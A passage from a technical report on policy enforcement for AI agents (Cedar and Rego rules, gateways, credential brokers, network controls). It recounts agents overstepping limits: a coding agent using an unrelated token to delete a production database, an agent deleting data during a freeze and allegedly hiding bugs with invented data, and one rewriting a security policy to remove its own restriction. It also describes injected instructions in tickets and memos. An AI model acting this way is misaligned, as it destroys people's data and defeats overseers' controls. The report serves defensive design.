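Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose open-source policy engine. The refund rule could look like this, with times in seconds:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "refund_order"
  "refunds:write" in input.principal.rights
  input.resource.tenant == input.principal.tenant
  input.context.now - input.resource.placed_at < 30 * 24 * 60 * 60
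  input.context.amount < 50000
}
```

All the lines in braces must hold, so the rule makes the same decisions as the Cedar version. Default deny and the priority of forbid rules are built into Cedar, but a Rego author has to write `default allow := false` and decide how prohibitions combine with permissions. Teams can make these choices differently, so a reviewer has to check them in each set of rules.

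Rego can do more than Cedar. Its rules can combine the request with other data loaded into the engine, for example to compare an order with the customer's refund history. Cedar has no loops or regular expressions. AWS says it left out loops and stateful operations so that evaluation always finishes and policies can still be analyzed. tianpan.co considers Rego harder to learn, and also mentions Cerbos, an engine whose rules use the configuration format YAML, as a choice for teams that don't want a new language but can accept less expressive rules.

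Claims about speed shouldn't decide the choice. tianpan.co puts OPA's response time at well under a millisecond and Cerbos's at under one millisecond, but cites no measurements. AWS, which developed Cedar, argues from the language's design rather than from measurements that evaluation time grows linearly in common cases. Even a full millisecond would add only 0.2% to a model response of 500 milliseconds, the fastest in Maiti's range. For refunds, Cedar's built-in defaults and analysis seem more valuable than Rego's flexibility, though a company that already runs OPA for other systems could reasonably choose Rego.

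### Cedar in front of real tools

In AgentCore, the gateway stands between the agent and its remote tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the gateway intercepts every call that passes through it and has the policy engine evaluate the call before the tool runs. Once a company attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. It also uses partial evaluation to find tools that the rules would always deny, and leaves them out when the agent asks for a list. AWS's claim that a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know about is too strong, because a model can guess a tool's name or copy it from a malicious ticket. The gateway would deny the call anyway, so the shorter list mainly prevents wasted attempts.

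Developers can write the rules in plain English. In the example from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a developer writes one sentence that lets the user `refund-agent` make refunds below $500, and a language model translates it into a candidate Cedar rule. AgentCore generates a schema that formally describes the available tools and their arguments, and checks that the rule refers only to things in the schema. Cedar's analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. The model uses any errors to correct the rule. When a developer attaches the rules to a gateway, AgentCore analyses them together and rejects the set if it finds a logical error.

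AWS says the checks significantly improve the accuracy of the generated rules, but it publishes no figures. The checks can't resolve an unclear instruction. AWS warns against writing "when the amount is reasonable" or "A or B and C", which can be read two ways. A model could translate either one into a valid rule that the writer didn't intend, so somebody still has to read the generated Cedar rules.

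AgentCore's documented request doesn't include everything the refund rule needs. Its resource is the gateway rather than the order, and its other details come from the login token and the tool call. Neither reliably gives the order's real tenant or date, so the refund tool would have to check those itself. AWS's *Policy Overview* lists date comparisons as unsupported, but its later explanation of Cedar includes a rule that compares dates, so a company should test any date condition before relying on it.

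Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a similar check in Strands, a toolkit for building agents, where the harness runs the check before each tool call. If the check can't resolve the caller's identity, it denies all calls, but this protection seems to require the developer to supply a function that identifies the caller. Without one, the principal defaults to a user named "anonymous", which matches any rule that permits all principals to use a tool. Errors in the policy engine always lead to a denial. For errors in their own functions, developers can also choose a setting that lets the call proceed, which a company should avoid for anything that moves money.

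Companies that connect tools through MCP don't get such rules from the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision of 28 July, makes authorization optional and applies it at the transport level, using OAuth scopes to decide whether a client may make a request to a server. A server may consider a request's arguments when choosing which scopes to require, but the specification defines no rules for particular tools or arguments, so a limit such as $500 has to be set elsewhere.

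A denial under MCP can also lead to wider access. When a server rejects a request for insufficient scope, a client acting for a user should request a new token with both the missing scopes and those it requested before. An agent that performs many different operations could therefore get a broad token, although the authorization server or the user may refuse the extra scopes.

*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard way to map an MCP tool and its arguments to the four inputs of a decision, so that a gateway could send them to any compatible policy engine. It was a first draft in February. Olivier works for Cerbos, which would benefit from such a standard.

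### Turning a clinical policy into rules

A refund limit is easy to write as a rule, but most companies also have long documents about how staff should behave. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested how well a language model could translate such a document into code. Their method resembles AWS's. It takes the agent's system prompt, its tool definitions and the written policy, and generates a Cedar schema from the tools. Gemini 3 Pro then writes candidate rules. Cedar's software checks them for invalid syntax, references to things outside the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and Gemini gets up to three attempts to fix the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges, in two steps, whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

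Mondl and colleagues applied this to MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had written one for an earlier study with the help of GPT-5.2, and had hand-coded 23 of its rules. Mondl's team also had Claude Opus 4.7 write Cedar versions of further restrictions that were in Hong's tool server but not in the written policy.

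According to the published rule files, the policy has 56 items in eight sections. Four sections have no rules because they cover how the agent presents itself, frames clinical reasoning, describes its work and refuses misuse. Checking these would require judging the agent's text, and the engine receives only tool calls. The other sections have gaps for the same reason. For example, no rule prevents the agent from pasting a full patient record into a reply, filling in details the user never gave, or claiming that a task succeeded without checking.

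In the files, 17 of the 56 numbered items, or about 30%, have at least one rule. Mondl and colleagues give no total. They claim to cover substantially more of the policy than Hong and colleagues, but the comparison is too uncertain to support that. Their main text says the policy has 88 rules rather than 56 and doesn't explain the difference. By those figures, the hand-coded version covered 23 of 88, or 26%.

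To test the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many contained a call that Cedar would have blocked. Some tasks were ordinary, and others were prompts designed to make the agent break the policy. The agents used plain web requests, a set of typed tools, or typed tools with Hong's hand-coded rules added:

| Tasks | Tools | Runs unsafe by Hong's rules | Runs Cedar would have blocked | Runs with a write attempt that Cedar would have blocked |
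|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain requests | 39.0% | 91 of 300 (30.3%) | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 23.0% | 173 of 300 (57.7%) | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Typed tools and Hong's rules | 0% | 167 of 300 (55.7%) | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Plain requests | 78.0% | 36 of 50 (72.0%) | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 62.0% | 41 of 50 (82.0%) | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Typed tools and Hong's rules | 0% | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 32 of 32 |

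For plain requests, Cedar's block rate is lower than Hong's rate of unsafe runs on both kinds of task, although Mondl and colleagues say it is consistently higher and attribute this to broader coverage. A high block rate is good only if the blocked calls were wrong, which the experiment didn't measure. Cedar would have blocked 352 of the 358 runs that tried to write to a record, and a single rule against all writing would have blocked all 358.

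Judging by the rules that fired most often, many of these blocks would probably have stopped legitimate work. Two rules, which fired 416 times each, forbid any write until the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. The recorded runs evidently contained few such confirmations. Another rule, which fired 346 times, forbids every tool call while the last recorded result is an error. Under that rule, an agent that mistyped a query couldn't correct it the way Windley's agent corrected its file path. One of the rules copied from Hong's server rejects any service request (an order for a test or procedure) with a stated priority other than "stat" (immediate), but the written policy forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine order can satisfy both only by leaving the priority out.

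Some of the rules are also less certain than they look. One allows a prescription only if the user has confirmed an allergy check. Cedar evaluates this rule exactly, but the translation leaves the judgment of whether the user confirmed the check to a program that searches their earlier messages for words such as "checked", "reviewed" or "none". A user who wrote "none of these results are new" might count as having confirmed it.

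Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn off the protection entirely if overly strict rules make an agent too hard to use. Their work is good evidence that a model can turn a long document into valid Cedar that an engineer can read and correct, but it doesn't show that the rules would be right for a hospital.

### Common mistakes in the rules

A rule can fail to block an action when data is missing. Mondl and colleagues' two confirmation rules handle this case differently. Rule 2.4 forbids a write if the session data contains a confirmation field and the field is false. Rule 5.1 forbids a write unless the field exists and is true. If the program that supplies the session data fails, 2.4 matches nothing and 5.1 blocks every write. Without 5.1, the agent could then write to any record, whether or not the write had been confirmed.

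Strands Agents' documentation has a similar warning about deployment. A rule that forbids deploying to "production" will miss requests where the environment is missing or is written as "Production" or "prod". Permitting only "staging" and "dev" is safer. In Rego, the word `not` can cause a similar problem. A condition such as `not input.resource.frozen` is true when the order isn't frozen, but also when somebody forgot to supply that field.

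Misspelled names have the same uneven effect. If a permit rule misspells a tool's name, it matches nothing, so the agent can't use the tool and somebody soon notices. If a forbid rule has the same error, the agent can still use the tool and nobody notices. AWS writes the name of its sample refund tool with two underscores in some documents and three in others. Checking rules against a schema catches such misspellings. Strands, for example, rejects a rule for the tool `deleet_record` before the agent starts.

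Permit rules are often too broad because the author doesn't restrict the principal. An AWS tutorial rule lets any principal make refunds below $1,000, and AWS's getting-started guide creates a gateway with caller authentication switched off. AWS tells readers to turn authentication on in production, but developers copy examples, as the keys in MCP configuration files show. If a developer copied both examples unchanged, anyone who could reach the gateway could order those refunds. Wildcards can also make a rule too broad. Another AWS rule accepts any caller whose scopes contain the text `payment:process`, which would include a harmless-sounding scope such as `payment:process_preview`. Mondl and colleagues' rule set begins with a rule that permits everything, so the agent could use a new tool until somebody wrote a rule against it.

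The hardest mistake to find is a rule that trusts a value the agent supplied. AWS explains that the customer tier in its discount rule comes from the login token, which the model can't change, while the model writes the tool call's arguments. But one of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool's arguments. If an injected instruction made the agent enter yesterday's date for a two-year-old order, the rule would not block the refund.

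The model also writes the amount, but trusting it is less dangerous because the shop refunds whatever amount the agent enters. If the agent enters $40, the engine checks $40 and the customer receives $40. The date only describes the order, so a false one can change the engine's decision without changing the amount refunded. Engineers can therefore let rules read arguments that determine what the tool does, but should look up any fact about the world in the company's own records. Cedar's analysis won't catch a rule that relies on the model for such a fact, because the formulas it analyzes are the same whoever supplies the values.

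## Keeping every request on the controlled path

Even a correct rule has no effect on a request that never reaches the policy engine, and a broker can't limit a call that an agent makes with another key. Silverlock says his model's guarantees hold only if the agent's programs and network traffic can't bypass its checks.

The shop's refund agent could have a way around the broker. Its requests reach the broker because the variable `HTTPS_PROXY` gives the broker's address, but programs follow that variable only by convention. A program can ignore it, and an agent with a shell can clear it. To succeed, a request sent straight to the payment company needs an open network route and a credential that the company accepts. The broker's placeholder credential would fail, but a real key in an old script would work. Sending the customer list to a stranger's server would need only an open route.

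### Checks in the harness and on the network

Silverlock's model has checks in the harness, which handles tool calls, and at the network boundary, which the agent's connections must cross to leave its environment. The two have different information to work with:

| | Harness | Network boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The tool, its arguments and the task | The destination and type of connection, and the content only if a trusted component decrypts it |
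| A rule it can enforce | Refunds must be below $500 | Connections may go only to the payment company |
| What it covers | Calls through the tools the harness provides | All traffic that passes the boundary, including traffic from scripts the agent starts |
| What it misses | What a script does once it is running | What a request does at a permitted destination |

If the agent runs a script called `settle.py`, the harness has the command but may have no record of the requests the script makes. A firewall can block the script from connecting to an unknown server. But if the script connects to the payment company, the firewall can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one unless something decrypts the traffic.

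Silverlock wants the two checks to fail independently where possible. If a bug in the harness lets a forbidden call through, the network rules should still block a forbidden destination. If somebody opens the firewall by mistake, the agent should still have no tool for the forbidden operation. In his example, a finance agent reads a ledger memo in which an attacker has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. By then the policy has withdrawn the support operation, so the harness rejects the call, and the network rules separately block a direct connection to the same destination.

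The harness and network checks are only partly independent because they get their rules from the same place, so an error in those rules would affect both. If either check can't get the current rules, it has to block the request. Once the harness sends a permitted call to a remote tool server, the server makes its own connections from its own network. Neither check covers those connections, so the server's operator has to control them.

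### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day, before he had the data back.

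According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that the token could do anything else.

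The agent then used `curl`, a command-line program for web requests, to send Railway's API the token and a `volumeDelete` operation for a volume that held production data. The API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume and its backups, in a single call that Crane says took nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

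Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab adds that the token was account-scoped, the broadest kind Railway issues. The backups were not lost, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters.

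Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). But PocketOS had been without its recent data for more than 30 hours when Crane wrote his post. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

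The account of what happened before the API call comes mainly from Crane. Railway could confirm from its own records that somebody used a valid token to delete a volume, but not why. Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to his question and may have produced a plausible reason rather than the real one. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive Git commands, which, read literally, doesn't cover a request to a hosting provider.

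Railway already had a safeguard against such a mistake, but only in its dashboard. Anyone who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted volumes immediately. A Railway employee explains this difference in *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a support thread in which a customer wanted to recover data from a different volume, deleted on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

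### Four controls against the same request

PocketOS could have tried to prevent the deletion by removing stored keys, narrowing the token, adding a gateway rule or blocking direct network access. Some of these would have worked alone, but only under certain conditions:

| Control | Would it have stopped the deletion alone? |
|---|---|
| Removing stored keys | Yes, if it covered every Railway credential the agent could reach |
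| Limiting the token to domain operations | Yes, but Railway's documentation lists no such token |
| Limiting the token to one environment | Yes for a staging token, but probably not for a production one |
| A gateway rule against volume deletion | No, because the request didn't go through a gateway |
| Blocking direct connections to Railway | Yes, but if the agent needed Railway for its work, it would also have needed a gateway with a suitable rule |

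Removing the stored token is the simplest of these. Without a credential, the agent's request would have failed. But if the file was in Git, deleting the file would have left the token in the repository's history, so PocketOS would also have had to revoke it.

An agent can also use programs that are already logged in. Railway tells coding agents on a user's machine to use its command-line tool, which saves a login session on that machine. The tool can run any public API operation that the session permits, so allowing this one program doesn't limit the agent to harmless operations. *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem*, a blog post by the identity company ZITADEL, describes how Claude, while helping to debug something unrelated, began testing whether the Google Cloud command-line tool installed on the machine could reach any data. This caused no harm, but a search of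 the machine for key files might not have revealed this route.

Narrowing a token to fit the job is hard. Crane complained that every Railway token had full rights. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed, but that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway did have narrower tokens, but Crane was right that the available scopes didn't match the job. According to Railway's *Public API*, the narrowest token works for one environment in one project, and the documentation lists no limit on the operations it allows there.

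A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion. But Crane wanted to manage domains for his company's services, probably the live ones. The narrowest token for that job would have worked in production, where the volume was. Railway also offers OAuth access at viewer, member and admin levels. These come closer to limiting operations, but none covers domains alone.

The agent used its shell to contact Railway directly, so a gateway rule against `volumeDelete` would have had no request to check. Predefined tools restrict an agent only while it uses them, so Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools in Railway's own MCP server mean "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

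The gateway rule would have been effective if direct connections had been blocked and the gateway had been the only route to Railway. The gateway would also have had to read the body of each request, because Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which the body names the operation and every operation goes to the same address. A rule that checked only the destination would treat a request to list domains and a request to delete a volume alike. The gateway should also replace any token the agent supplies with a narrower one of its own, where the service offers them, so that a token found in a file gives the agent no extra rights.

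The block should permit only listed destinations. The agent sent its request to an address ending in `railway.app`, but Railway's current documentation gives one ending in `railway.com`. If both addresses worked, a rule that blocked only the documented one would have missed the request.

For PocketOS, revoking the token would have taken the least effort. The block and the gateway rule together protect better, because they don't depend on somebody finding every stray credential. But a developer needs to open Railway's dashboard in her browser, so the block has to apply to the agent and not to her whole computer. The practical way to do this is to run the agent in a container or on a separate machine with its own network rules.

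### Routes that people and agents open

The PocketOS agent used an existing route that nobody had closed. In NordLayer's Confluence case, an employee and an assistant created a new route by using an API token to bypass the restricted MCP connection. TechRadar notes that the employee may only have wanted convenience, and doesn't report whether the company had blocked the pages on purpose.

If the block was deliberate, it applied to the connection and not to the pages. A personal API token normally carries the rights of the person who creates it, so Confluence would normally have allowed access. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says security controls only cover cases someone foresaw, and that agents don't know a company's rules because nobody has trained them the way a company trains its employees. But the employee presumably had some idea that the official connection was restricted, and asked anyway.

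A company can close some of these routes at the service itself. Railway's *access groups* applies a person's project access to everything they sign in to, including the dashboard, API, command-line tool and MCP server. If Confluence had worked this way, a page blocked through one route would have been blocked through the others. This wouldn't help if the company wanted the employee to read the pages but didn't want an AI service to receive them, because the assistant would be using her rights. The company would then have to restrict the assistant's network access or control who can create API tokens.

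Agents also open new routes without anyone suggesting it. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes a report by Glow, an endpoint security company. Developers commonly attach screenshots to proposed code changes to show reviewers the effect. A person can do this on GitHub's website, but the command-line interface that agents use has no equivalent for private repositories. Some agents therefore uploaded the screenshots to a public repository and linked to them from the private one. The images included client information and financial data.

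A network rule that allowed GitHub would not have stopped these uploads to public repositories, because private and public repositories share a destination. Company-wide GitHub settings would not have covered most of the uploads, since 93% of cases involved repositories under the developer's own username. A harness check on creating public repositories or uploading to them could have blocked the uploads. At one company, the workaround became part of a skill, a set of written instructions that agents reuse, and many agents then followed it for every ticket.

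In both cases, the approved route couldn't do the task. A company that blocks a workaround without providing another way to attach a screenshot or read a page will probably see a different one soon.

### How CB4A tries to prevent bypass

Hartman rates broker bypass as a high-severity threat in his CB4A draft. He takes his countermeasures from cloud access security brokers, products that control employees' use of cloud services and have dealt with the same problem for more than a decade.

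The most basic measure is to keep agents away from the vault. The agent's environment must have no network connection to the vault, no cloud permission to read secrets and no access to files that store credentials. Only the delivery point, which fetches credentials for approved requests, can reach the vault. This protects the keys in the vault but not copies that people left elsewhere, such as the token in PocketOS's file.

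Hartman also wants the network to enforce the route, because a compromised agent won't follow it voluntarily. He suggests firewall rules that block direct connections from agents to brokered services. A company could also change its DNS, which translates names into network addresses, so that a brokered service's name leads to the broker's proxy. On its own, the DNS change is weak, because a program that already has the service's numeric address can bypass the proxy. Combined with a firewall, it lets ordinary tools reach the proxy without being modified.

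These measures suit Model A, which sends every call through the proxy, better than Model B, the short-lived token approach that Hartman recommends. Under Model B the agent calls the service directly, so a firewall that blocked all direct calls would also block the legitimate ones. Hartman's remaining option solves this with a sidecar beside the agent, which intercepts outgoing traffic and forwards only requests that carry a token issued by the broker. A company that adopts Model B therefore still needs a component in the path of every call, and loses some of the simplicity that makes the model attractive.

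To catch requests that still bypass the broker, Hartman recommends comparing the service's audit log with the broker's. If the payment company recorded 31 refunds in a day and the broker recorded 30, somebody made a refund outside the broker. The same comparison could have revealed the Confluence token, since the wiki's log would show calls with a credential that the broker never issued. This check requires the service to keep a detailed log, and it detects a bypass only after the request. PocketOS would have learned of the deletion sooner, but only after the volume was gone.

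Decoy credentials can raise an alarm earlier. Hartman has the broker end the agent's session when anyone touches one, and he also recommends placing decoys in the services themselves. They seem well suited to agents that search for keys, as the PocketOS agent did. If that agent had tried a decoy first, the request would have failed and triggered an alert. But the real token was on the same machine, and a decoy doesn't stop an agent from using it. Alerts on reading a decoy can also be false alarms, because an agent may read a whole settings file for an innocent reason, so alerts on use are more informative.

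Hartman acknowledges that some risk remains on machines with broad network access and where network rules aren't feasible, such as on shared development machines without isolated containers. Many coding agents run on developers' own computers, where conditions can be much the same. In one of his attack scenarios, an agent takes a credential from a configuration file on its own machine. Something similar happened at PocketOS four weeks after he published the draft.

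### When the controls themselves fail

If the policy engine crashes, the enforcement point can either let every request through (failing open) or block every request (failing closed). Failing open keeps the shop's refunds running, but no rules apply until the engine recovers, so an attacker who could crash the engine could bypass the rules at will.

CB4A requires the broker to fail closed, issuing no credentials if the decision point, the delivery point, the vault or the audit log is unavailable. The audit log is included because without it nobody could reconstruct what the agents did. If the human-approval service fails, low-risk requests that need no approval continue, and the broker denies the rest. If the identity system SPIRE fails, no new agent session can start, but existing identities remain valid until they expire.

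This makes the agent less available, because it now depends on every one of these components. Suppose the decision point, delivery point, vault and audit log each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All four are available together about 99.6% of the time, which leaves about 2.9 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for a single component. A few hours' delay is probably acceptable for refunds, but an agent that restarts failed servers might be unable to work during the outage it is needed to fix.

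A broker outage can also lead an agent to bypass the broker. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token after it hit a credential problem, and a broker that fails closed would create a similar problem. If the agent can reach stray keys and the network is open, it may find another way to finish the task, so failing closed protects the company only if the other routes are also closed. It would help if the harness stopped the task when the broker was unavailable, instead of returning an error for the model to work around.

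People are also tempted to bypass the broker. Hartman lists "fail-open under pressure" as a high-severity threat, in which an organisation creates undocumented ways around the broker because an outage is holding up work. For example, an engineer might put a permanent key in a settings file during the outage and then forget about it. Hartman regards the remaining risk as a matter of governance, which is reasonable because no setting in the broker can stop an administrator from creating a key somewhere else.

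His alternative is an official emergency procedure called break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm. Two people must authorise it together. It bypasses the decision point but still writes to the audit log, expires after 30 minutes by default, and leads to a mandatory review. The engineer gets past the outage without leaving a permanent key behind.

The procedure bypasses only the decision point, so it wouldn't help if the vault were down. It also depends on the audit log, so a log failure would apparently block emergency access too. A company could reduce this risk by keeping a second log on separate infrastructure.

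Hartman also leaves the emergency procedure out of CB4A's core version, although that version already fails closed. A company that built only the core would have no approved way to get access during an outage, which is probably when people are most likely to invent their own. A single developer running the broker on one machine couldn't use the two-person rule. Both should decide in advance what will happen in an outage, including who may create a temporary key and who will revoke it.

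## Permitted actions that still do harm

Suppose the shop's refund agent holds no payment key, each of its requests goes through the gateway, and the policy engine checks each request against a correct rule. The agent can still send the money to the wrong customer. This is an action-level failure, a harmful action that an agent carries out with valid credentials and within the written rules. The broker and the policy engine have no basis for blocking it.

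### Two situations, one request

The policy engine decides using only the principal, action, resource and context it receives, so it can't take into account other facts about the situation, including those nobody recorded. If a harmless request and a harmful one have the same attributes, any rule based on those attributes gives both the same answer. Denying some requests at random wouldn't help, because it would block both equally often.

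The shop's rule allows a refund below $500 on one of its own orders from the last 30 days, if the caller holds the refund right. Suppose the customer behind order 1042 complains and the model copies the number as 1024, which is another customer's order from the same week. The engine receives a request to refund $40 on order 1024, the same request it would receive if the buyer of order 1024 had complained. The rule allows the refund in both cases, but it is correct only in the second.

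The limit on refund amounts has a similar weakness. The engine stores nothing between requests, so it evaluates each refund separately. It denies one refund of $500 but allows forty of $499, which total $19,960. The payment company may refuse to refund more than the original charge, but an agent with access to enough large orders could still issue all forty.

A rule has to treat such requests alike, so the shop can only choose the mistake that costs less. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *L* the loss from allowing a harmful one, and *c* the cost of denying a harmless one. Allowing them all costs less when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* < *c*/(*c* + *L*). If a wrong refund loses $40 and a wrong denial costs $5 in staff time, the shop should allow the refunds as long as fewer than about 11% of them are wrong. If wrongly deleting a production database costs $100,000 and wrongly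 denying a deletion costs $50 of an engineer's time, the company should deny deletion requests when more than about one in 2,000 is harmful. A rule that allows small refunds and forbids deletions may therefore be the best available, even though it will sometimes allow a wrong refund or block a harmless deletion.

The argument applies to any checker that has only these attributes, including a manager who gets an order number and an amount to approve. A checker with more information can do better. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, describes the hardest case as an agent that is manipulated, or drifts from its intended behaviour, without ever breaking a rule. It sells a detector that learns each agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Such a detector could catch an agent that makes forty refunds in an hour instead of its usual two, but it would be unlikely to catch the refund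 on order 1024, which looks like any other.

### The wrong object or the wrong moment

The miscopied order number is an example of the right operation on the wrong object. Agents can make the same mistake when reading data. *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, in Help Net Security, quotes the head of IT operations at a mid-sized company whose agent pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. This led to inaccurate reporting, which the company took a while to trace to its source. A wrong read like this can be harder to notice than a wrong refund, because nothing in either system changes and no customer complains. The PocketOS deletion may also have been an operation on the wrong object.

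Timing can also make an ordinary action harmful. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent when he discovered that it had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware. The deletion happened during what he called "a code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change the system.

Lemkin and Replit both say the deletion happened. Lemkin posted about it on X on 18 July, as The Stack reported. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had "deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. NDTV reproduces his post, along with his promise of a refund and an investigation. NDTV's summary says the agent deleted a code base, but Masad's post refers to data. Lemkin also alleged that the agent had covered up bugs with invented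 data and reports, but his account is the only source for that claim. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, yet he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

According to Masad, an agent working in development could reach production data, so the platform itself had given it that access. Lemkin complained that the agent ignored all orders, which suggests that the freeze was an instruction in the conversation rather than a database setting. If so, a check of the agent's database permissions would have returned the same result during the freeze as before it.

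If the platform had recorded the freeze as an attribute, a rule could have denied every write while the freeze was on. Replit's remedies were of this kind. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans. The case supports the modest claim that a rule can't use information the platform doesn't supply. Separating the databases also has a limit, since an agent with legitimate work in production still needs access there.

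Paying a bill twice is a more routine example. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent does this with a real employee or system login, so security tools register an authorized user doing an authorized task. The second payment is identical to the first and is wrong only because the first has already gone through. Accounting software has long dealt with duplicate invoices by recording which ones the company has paid, and a policy engine can use the same record if someone connects the two.

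### Permitted steps that add up

The forty refunds do harm through their total. Harm can also come from the order of an agent's actions. An agent may have good reason to read the customer list and good reason to email a supplier, but a company wouldn't want it to read the list and then email it to the supplier.

George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, described a case like this in March 2026 at RSAC, a security conference in San Francisco. As VentureBeat (2026) reports it, an AI agent belonging to the chief executive of one of the 50 largest American companies by revenue lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident. Each step was permitted when the agent took it, because editing the policy made the next step allowed.

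In Kurtz's second story, also from a Fortune 50 company, 100 agents were working together in Slack. One posted about a defect it had found in some code, and another committed a fix. No person had approved the handoff, and the team found out afterwards.

SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) confirms that Kurtz told stories like these on stage, but its details differ. In its version, a company gave an agent its security policy to read, and the agent promptly rewrote the policy to get around the guardrails. The article doesn't mention missing permissions or a Fortune 50 company. Both reports rely on Kurtz's account, and the events remain unconfirmed. He named neither company, and his firm sells software that monitors agents.

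The mechanism is possible whether or not the story is true, and a company can check whether it is exposed. VentureBeat recommends listing every agent that can write to security policies, firewall rules or access settings. A forbid rule could then keep all agents away from those resources, because here the harmful request can be distinguished from harmless ones by the resource it names, which is the policy itself. The rule would have to be stored where the agents can't edit it, or they could remove it in the same way. When VentureBeat compared products from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks that month, it found none with a dedicated check for an agent that rewrites its own rules.

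### Harmful content in a permitted channel

Suppose the refund agent may email customers, and its reply to one customer includes another's home address. The tool is permitted and the recipient is correct. The policy engine receives the text of the email only as a string of characters. A rule could search that string for card numbers, but it couldn't easily determine whether the recipient should see the information in it, since the same address would be appropriate in an email to the person who lives there.

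*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models make this judgment themselves. It builds on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A tool call that sends an email states the sender and the recipient, but the other three have to be inferred.

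Each of their 125 cases gives an agent a task that ends in a message, such as reporting to a superior or writing to an outside partner. The agent searches simulated emails, chats and meeting notes. These normally hold four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get, such as the worst price the company would accept in a negotiation. Fu and colleagues then counted the cases in which the message disclosed at least one sensitive item, the share of sensitive items disclosed, and the share of essential items that got through. They tested nine models and tried two protective prompts on GPT-5:

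| Model | Cases with at least one leak | Sensitive items leaked | Essential items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (fewest leaks) | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, told to weigh each item against the recipient's role | 22.1% | 9.0% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 (most leaks) | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

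DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipients needed. Models that conveyed more also tended to leak more. Each protective prompt reduced the share of cases with leaks by about six points, but also reduced GPT-5's useful content by 8 to 12 points.

Ordinary requests from honest users made the leaks worse. GPT-5 leaked more when the instruction stressed that the task was important and asked it to be thorough. When the user also listed the sources to draw on, without filtering them first, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models leaked more, and Fu and colleagues think this is partly because the smaller ones overlooked the sensitive details.

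Every case contained planted secrets, so the figures don't estimate how often office email leaks. GPT-5.2 wrote much of the material, simulated the tools and judged the results. Its judgments agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models may mean little. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better. But the finding that stricter prompts also suppress useful content seems likely to hold, because secrets and useful content often appear in the same document.

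### Injected instructions that stay within scope

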